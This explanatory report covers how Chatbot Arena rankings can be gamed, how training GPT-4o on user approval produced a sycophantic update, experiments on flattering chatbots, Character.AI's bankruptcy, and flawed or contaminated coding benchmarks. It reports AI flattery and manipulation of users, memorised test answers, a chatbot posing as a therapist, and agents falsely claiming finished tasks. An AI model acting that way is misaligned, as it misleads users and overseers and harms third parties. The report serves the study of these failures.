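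A company could see how each of these variants scored and release only the best. Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice began before the period their data cover. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead on the 21st. No company develops a new model in a week, so Google had probably been testing several at once.

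The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that the study grew out of Cohere's complaints about how rarely its models appeared.

Arena denied giving any company preferential treatment. It said that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that larger companies submit more because they develop more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, at least twice as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised to "explicitly state" in future rules that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear to everyone.

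The operators also said they designed the policy to stop companies from reporting their highest test score, because the Arena publishes scores only for released models. Willison found this disappointing. A company that can test dozens of models and release the top scorer still has a reason to game the ranking, and the public never sees the other results.

### How much luck adds to the best of several scores

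Suppose a company tests ten variants that are all equally good. Each score has a standard error of 10 points, meaning that luck in the voting typically moves it up or down by about that much. The company publishes the highest. On average, the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is

1.54 × 10 ≈ 15 points.

By the rating formula, a 15-point lead looks like a win rate of about 52% against a model that is in fact just as good. The gain grows slowly with more variants:

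| Variants tested | Expected gain from luck | Apparent win rate against an equal model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 50.8% |
| 10 | 15 points | 52.2% |
| 27 | 20 points | 52.9% |
| 50 | 22 points | 53.2% |

Users would hardly notice a small difference in score, but it can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, to Chatbot Arena without telling its operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

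Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping error margins, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because picking the best of several scores helps precisely when the scores are noisy.

The operators have a better case on the size of the effect. An early version of the paper used a simulation to put the gain at around 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, criticised that simulation for assuming an arbitrary spread of scores. The revised paper gives about 50 points for 20 variants, while Arena's simulation found about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports a figure close to Arena's. With evenly matched opponents and no ties, the standard error is about 10 points after 1,200 votes and about 6 after 3,000. At 3,000 votes each, the best of 50 variants would gain about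 14 points.

The advantage also shrinks after release. If a model enters the leaderboard with a score that is 15 points too high by chance after 1,200 votes, another 1,200 votes will on average cut the excess to 7 or 8 points.

A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require the scores to vary by about 27 points, which is more than noise alone would produce after thousands of votes. The variants would have to differ in how well they please voters. Such differences do occur. Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, although part of that gap may be luck. Arena's operators don't see this as a problem, because they consider helping a company find its best model part of a benchmark's job. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they said that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" is positive, but whether that is right depends on what the voters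 reward.

### Unequal access to the questions

Companies that host their own models also receive the questions visitors ask those models, which are useful for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. The shares differ partly because the site showed some models far more often. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. Private variants also bring in data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

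Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest companies happen to have many of them. It also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put the true share at 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how "open" is defined. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models alone, and adding the 29.7% for other downloadable models brings the total to 38.6%.

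To measure how much training on Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. GPT-4o chose between each version's answers and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
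|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose by a relative 112%, while the score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell slightly. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result does not establish a 112% gain on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had relied on a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for models trained on Arena data. Their claim that the gains are specific to the Arena also needs more support, because MMLU doesn't test conversation and the model may have become better at conversation in general.

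The data would help in any case. Among the questions from December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues also found that the site had stopped showing 205 models, although its public list of retired models named only 47. Retiring models can distort the ratings of those that remain. Russian questions, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model retired early was judged on a different mix of questions from later models. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final order of all four. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

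### What voters reward

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly different traits are associated with winning votes. Positive numbers mean that voters favour a trait, and zero means no association. Structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) scored highest, above factual correctness (0.11) and confident statements (0.10). Voters tended to reject answers that were more concise (−0.09) or admitted more uncertainty (−0.05). All of these associations are weak, so voters aren't simply choosing the longest answer, but a developer who wanted more votes would still have a reason to make a model's answers longer and more confident.

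People may also prefer answers that agree with them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models trained to predict human preferences favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did. This preference matters even more when a company trains its chatbot directly on users' approval.

Since August 2024, the operators have tried to correct for style. They add differences in length and formatting to the rating formula, which then estimates how two models would compare if their answers looked alike. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, reported in *Does style matter?* (2024) that this changed the ranking, and suggested style as an explanation for why the small GPT-4o-mini had ranked so high and Claude so low. It found that length had a much larger effect than formatting. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues introduced a later correction for emojis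 and positive tone.

It is unclear how much a ranking should correct for style. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, so correcting for it can remove part of what makes an answer good. Arena concedes that positive answers may also be better ones and that its data can't separate the two. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on a similar French site, found that the effects of formatting, length and language overlap, so it is hard to say which of them voters respond to. Correcting for style also doesn't address wrong answers.

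### Whether votes predict usefulness

Voters often can't tell whether an answer is true. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and so competes with Arena, reviewed 500 of the leaderboard's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two careful reviewers would disagree.

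The best evidence on accuracy comes from Arena itself, which in 2026 had AI search agents check more than 2 million factual claims from about 170,000 battles. Roughly 87% of the claims in ordinary chats were true. Accuracy and popularity had only a weak positive correlation across models. OpenAI's models generally held or improved their position when accuracy counted for more, while Anthropic's and Google's stayed level or fell.

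Most of the top models lost points when accuracy counted. This is partly expected, since any group selected for doing well on one measure tends to do less well on another that is weakly related to it. Accuracy alone would also make a bad ranking, because a model that refuses to answer never says anything false. Arena therefore lets visitors switch on a combined ranking, in which accuracy has a default weight of 25%.

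Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, used Arena choices to estimate how much users have gained from newer models, and attributed 61% of the average user's gain to greater intelligence, rising to 71% for coding. Voters therefore seem to respond to ability as well as presentation. However, the estimate assumes that people's choices reveal what is good for them, which is doubtful when they can't spot an error. It also leaves out effects on anyone other than the user.

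The voters also have their own interests. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Software developers are overrepresented among the site's users, and a limit of 12,000 characters kept out longer documents. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patient records would learn little from these users' votes. More importantly, people vote right after reading an answer, before they can act on it. Someone who votes for bad legal advice and then follows it may not discover the mistake until months later, and the vote still counts in the model's favour.

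### The money attached to rank

Arena raised $100 million in May 2025 at a valuation of $600 million, and another $150 million in January 2026 at $1.7 billion, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* (Bort, 2026). It raised another $200 million in October 2026 at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

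Arena's revenue comes largely from the companies it ranks. Since September 2025 it has sold evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. According to Sacra, developers can test a model before release and pay according to how many battles, votes and questions they use. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualized sales rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million by June.

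Arena has an obvious conflict of interest because it takes money from developers whose models it ranks, although it would lose its main asset if people stopped trusting the ranking. It publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check the method but not every vote. A more likely problem than unfair scoring is that a paying developer can test its models on Arena's voters more than a university lab can afford to.

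It is less clear how much a developer gains from a high rank. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes the leaderboard as influencing funding, product launches and publicity, but does not quantify that influence. Meta's 27 variants and its customised model are better evidence that companies value a high rank.

### Rules and standing in late 2026

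Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules as of October 2026, which address the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a leaderboard score before a model's official release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be retested. Arena's April 2026 rules let developers choose the standing instructions their public models received during testing, but the October rules omit that permission.

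Arena has also adopted some of what Singh and colleagues asked for. It keeps a public list of retired models. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since July 2025 it has given less weight to battles between models that appear often, and since September 2025 it has marked the score of any model it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. But Arena has not met the researchers' most urgent request, which was to publish every score. Companies may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before it has a stable rating. Singh and colleagues suggested a limit of three variants at a time, but the only limit in Arena's rules is the system's capacity.

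New ways of collecting votes have brought new biases. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. It found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that models did better when an earlier answer in the chat came from the same company. Arena now corrects for both biases.

Arena was still adding models to its leaderboard on December 3 and says it attracts tens of millions of visitors a month, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The company now also uses measures other than votes. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models by what people do while an AI agent works for them, such as downloading the finished file or asking it to try again. In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which counts failures such as taking unauthorised actions or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Downloading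 a file is a better sign of usefulness than a vote, though it doesn't show whether the file was any good.

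## GPT-4o and training a chatbot on user approval

Votes on Chatbot Arena decide a model's public rank. A company can also train a model on its own users' reactions, so that the model learns to write what people approve of. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and in April 2025 it had to withdraw an update that had caused the model to flatter users. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and researchers have since run several experiments on how flattering chatbots affect people.

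### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users or agreed with them excessively, which researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

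To make a chat model, OpenAI first trains a base model on good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of response more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

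The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The other changes involved fresher data and the model's memory of its users, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and outsiders can't rerun the training to check it.

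The update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. In A/B tests, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests focused on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. No test required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model "felt" slightly off.

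Managers had to choose between good numbers and a vague unease about the update. By OpenAI's own account, they launched it because the users who had tried it responded well, a decision the company later called "the wrong call". User approval had also been part of the training, so it was a de facto objective in both the training and the release decision.

According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, the version that won the A/B tests, known inside the company as "HH", became the favourite because its users came back more often. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone had raised a warning.

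By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28. The rollback took about a day.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to consider blocking a launch over problems with personality or honesty, even when A/B tests look good. It planned to run trials with volunteers and give users more choice of personalities. It also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate thumbs-up, but people can stay satisfied for years with harmful advice, such as advice that ended a friendship.

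### How a sum of rewards can favour flattery

OpenAI's accounts don't give the actual weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer points out the flaw, and a flattering answer praises the plan. The main reward signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The approval signal, which predicts how users will react, scores them 0.4 and 0.8. If approval has the weight *w*, then

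reward = (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × approval.

With *w* = 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 and the flattering one scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64, so training favours the candid answer. If *w* is above one third, the flattering answer scores higher.

Two smaller changes can together have the same effect. For example, one team might raise *w* to 0.3, while another gives the model a memory of earlier chats, which lets it tailor its praise to the user and raises the flattering answer's approval score from 0.8 to 0.9.

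| Version | Reward for candid answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| More weight on approval | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Memory | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Both changes | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Each team could test its own change and find that candid answers still score higher. Flattering answers score higher only when OpenAI combines the two changes, and then by just 0.01. Even a small lead matters, because training repeats the comparison over many conversations and pushes the model in the same direction each time.

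Training on user approval counts a thumbs-up for a compliment the same as one for a useful answer, so it can produce a flattering chatbot even though nobody in this example wants one.

GPT-4o had learned from users' preferences even before this update. A Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, describes a method known inside OpenAI as LUPO ("local user preference optimization"). It used people's choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this method scored hardly better on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept using the method despite warnings from some staff. Ordinary benchmarks would therefore have missed much of what made GPT-4o popular, as well as what later went wrong with it.

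### What flattering chatbots do to people

The best-known experiments are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* begins by measuring how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions 48% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

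The figure for ordinary advice counts only replies that explicitly took a side, which for the median model were 885 of 3,027.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested the effects of sycophantic replies. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were after sycophantic replies.

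| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, but half a point is still a large difference for one short conversation. In messages to the other person, 50% of participants who received the sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and said they were more likely to use the AI again. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered people's trust in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

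The live chat experiment compared a flattering chatbot with a harshly critical one, so it doesn't show how far either one moved people from what they would have thought without a chatbot. According to the instructions in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The researchers had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some of the people who felt less need to apologise may have had little to apologise for.

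Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Cheng and Lee, later compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. The critic may therefore account for part of the earlier effect, although the questions in the two papers were not exactly the same.

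Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, randomly assigning each to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm.

People with the sycophantic version became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social lives than people with the neutral version, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. This difference is small (0.20 standard deviations), and the two groups did not differ in emotional wellbeing or in time spent with other people. The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so the satisfaction result compares one chatbot with another and can't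 be used to judge whether people would have been better off with none.

### A newer model and a different result

All of those experiments used GPT-4o. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) also included GPT-5.2 in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,510 people in the United States a series of decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or chatted with an AI for about three minutes before deciding.

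The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of its arguments supported the participant's existing leaning. Yet its advice brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, when reinforcing those leanings should have moved them further apart. It also made answers 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82.3% had predicted that the advice would drive people apart.

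Extra sycophancy still cancelled most of the effect of the advice. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more supportive, the share of supporting arguments rose to 77% and the two groups hardly moved closer together, although they didn't become more extreme than people who had decided alone.

Both lines of research may be right, because they concern different situations. When a user is making a decision about a lottery, the chatbot can agree with them and still supply the odds. In a quarrel, it has only the user's account, and it may be most useful if it offers the other person's view. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention that view.

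### The trial of chatbot use and wellbeing

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested whether a chatbot's design affects loneliness. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

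People used the chatbot with the engaging voice longest, at 6.16 minutes a day compared with 4.35 for text. The differences in loneliness were tiny. On a scale from 1 to 4, people with either voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than people with text, and those who discussed personal topics scored 0.03 points higher than those who chose their own topics. These comparisons adjust for how long people used the chatbot, and since the voices increased use, they don't capture the full effect of giving someone a voice chatbot.

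People who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and people who are becoming lonelier may well talk to a chatbot more. There was also no group without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT helps or harms people on average. The results still give product teams good reason not to treat extra minutes as a sign that users are doing well.

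### Return visits as a target

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because OpenAI had until then cared more about impressive research demonstrations than about how often people used its products. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

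OpenAI still set targets for ChatGPT use after the rollback. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Under a target like this, a safety improvement looks like a failure if it leads people to talk to the chatbot less, whether or not they are better off.

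Advertising could strengthen the incentive, because longer conversations leave room for more advertisements, whereas a subscriber pays the same fee however long the conversation lasts. Fortune (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was delaying its advertising plans to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Subscriptions also create pressure to keep people coming back. OpenAI missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was struggling to keep subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

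Some users were very attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026, they protested that its successor, GPT-5.2, was cold by comparison. An earlier protest had persuaded the company to keep the model. This time only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be perhaps 100,000 people. The decision shows that OpenAI doesn't give users everything they ask for, though it would have been harder to make if more users had objected.

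### Character.AI

Character.AI depended on engagement even more than OpenAI did. Its users talked with invented characters that served as friends, therapists or romantic partners. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. State attorneys general said in a court notice that more than 20 million people used the service each month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

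Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a romantic and sexual attachment to one of the characters. Early in 2026 the company settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*), but the settlements don't establish that a chatbot caused a death.

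The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its assets up for sale. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a newly formed firm, won the auction for the app in early December. The firm will pay $24.7 million in cash for the platform, its models and 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The sale still needs court approval.

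That is about $1.20 per account. Bankruptcy sales tend to fetch low prices, and a buyer of this company had to consider legal risks, but the price is still evidence that years of heavy use had produced little lasting private value.

The sale could also harm users in a new way. Harrison Dupré reports that 42 attorneys general tried to block it because it includes people's private chats, and that they say 2.1 million of the accounts belong to minors. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a chatbot that posed as a therapist during a test by consumer groups and promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

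### Whether users' choices show a benefit

People who keep using a product usually benefit from it. Economists often treat such choices as evidence of benefit, and even use them to estimate its value in money. A company that sells subscriptions also has a reason not to harm its customers, because people who regret the purchase will cancel.

The experiments give this argument some support. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. They preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o by a wider margin. Users' complaints also helped end the April update within days.

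Ibrahim and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one over the neutral and challenging ones. However, the two studies compared the sycophantic chatbot with different alternatives. Conlon and Schwardmann's standard chatbot was already about as sycophantic as commercial products, and people didn't want more sycophancy than that. Ibrahim and colleagues removed validating language from their neutral chatbot's replies, which left less validation than most people wanted.

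Both results are consistent with people preferring roughly the amount of flattery that companies now supply. This would be expected if companies tune their models to users' approval, but it doesn't show that this amount is best for users. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than the standard one. Their participants moved further from their initial leanings when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments, so a more candid chatbot might have influenced them more.

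People may also choose a chatbot for reasons unrelated to its advice. Those who picked the sycophantic one said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood is a benefit in itself, and some users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) credit ChatGPT's validation with improving their mental health. This also makes the protests over GPT-4o hard to interpret. Users' distress at losing the model could mean that it did them a lot of good, but Fang and colleagues' questionnaire counts such distress as one sign of emotional dependence.

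The argument is weaker when people mistake a chatbot's flattery for an impartial opinion, because they then have no reason to cancel their subscriptions. Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

Customers' choices reveal even less about how a chatbot affects other people. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise, part of the harm falls on the friend who was owed the apology. This harm is an externality, and it would remain even if every subscriber understood exactly what the chatbot was doing.

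Much of the pressure on Character.AI came from lawsuits and state officials rather than departing customers, and it came after a child had died. By the states' count, millions of people were still using the service when it went bankrupt. The company's collapse therefore doesn't prove that harming customers is bad for business.

### How researchers measure sycophancy in late 2026

Most current tests measure what a chatbot writes. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading chat models of September 2026. They had another AI model count the arguments for and against the user's leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024. On this measure, the industry has not become less sycophantic since OpenAI withdrew its update.

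Companies can also study real conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues cite one such analysis by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which found sycophancy most often in relationship advice. For more severe problems, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) cites two methods from August 2026: DelusionEval, which measures chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, and a clinically validated way of auditing conversations about mental health. Measuring users' wellbeing is much slower because it requires a comparison group and repeated questionnaires over weeks or months.

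Researchers also disagree about what counts as sycophancy, a "fragmented construct" according to one survey of experts. The choice of measure matters. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of arguments predicted a chatbot's effect on decisions better than its agreement with the user did, and that flattery was the weakest predictor. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a warm tone influenced people's judgement no more than a machine-like one. A company that trained its chatbot to give fewer compliments could therefore report a lower flattery score even if the chatbot's advice remained just as one-sided.

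## Coding tests and the productivity of software developers

Coding has far more benchmarks than any other kind of work. It is also one of the easier fields for comparing test scores with benefits, because researchers have run randomised trials in which professional programmers used AI on their own projects. The first trial found that AI slowed the programmers down, at a time when coding scores were rising fast.

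### How a bug report becomes a test

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of problems that programmers have already solved in 12 open-source projects written in Python. On the code-sharing site GitHub, someone reports a bug or asks for a feature by opening an *issue*. Someone else answers with a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code. The project's *maintainers*, the people responsible for it, then merge the change or ask for improvements. Each task gives a model the text of an old issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and the model has to write its own change.

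Two sets of automatic tests grade the result. Those in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Those in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass after the change, so they catch changes that break something else. The tests are hidden from the model, which gets credit only if all of them pass.

Tests written for one fix can reject another that is just as good. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the original programmer had added a function called `get_annotation`. The tests require a function with that name, although the issue never mentions it, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug but tests for three, because the original pull request fixed all three.

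OpenAI tried to remove such tasks. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company released the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

Even a fair set of tests covers only what the code does in the cases someone thought to check. It doesn't measure whether another programmer could understand the code, whether it follows the project's conventions, or whether anyone badly needed the fix. The benchmark also covers a narrow range of work, mostly simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects, according to Epoch AI.

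The score also fed into decisions about safety. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company's rules for dangerous capabilities treated the ability to do software engineering without human help as a sign of medium risk. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

### How the scores lost their meaning

SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in model launch announcements. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same, giving two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

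One was that many of the remaining tasks were faulty. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that required details the description left open or checked for features it never mentioned. The rate for the whole benchmark is lower, since OpenAI picked tasks that gave o3 trouble, but the 82 flawed tasks still make up 16% of the 500. If nobody could solve those fairly, a perfect model would score about 84%, so a model at 80.9% could gain only about three more points.

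The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the project the task concerned, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Thirty-one tasks amount to 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

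OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. These examples clearly show contamination, but OpenAI did not publish how often it happened, so it is hard to say how many points it added to any one model's score.

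OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited that benchmark as well, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tasks have overly strict tests, and others have tests so loose that an incomplete fix can pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80%, at least 10% of all tasks are broken ones that the model passed. On those tasks, the model may have benefited from loose tests, guessed what the hidden tests required, or remembered the answer.

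In late 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark of that name "Flawed". Another test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, has agents work through a computer's command line. GitHub uses it to compare agents by cost as well as success, and notes that results vary from run to run. *ParanoiaEval* (October 2026) checks whether agents whose work has already passed its tests did unnecessary defensive work along the way. Its human raters are developers with at least five years of professional experience, which suggests that much of code quality still takes a person to judge.

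### What maintainers think of code that passes

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified (METR, 2026). It gave them 296 AI-written patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and asked whether they would merge each one, without telling them who or what had written it. The patches covered 95 issues and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

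The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68%, so a rejection is partly a matter of taste or luck. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if a model solved 34% of the issues with patches that the maintainers accepted, its adjusted score is 50%.

After that adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the patches that pass the automatic tests. Some rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's standards, but others broke other code or didn't fix the bug.

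METR also estimated the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when automatic tests judged the work and about eight minutes when maintainers did. The eight-minute figure is less reliable because SWE-bench has few very short or very long tasks.

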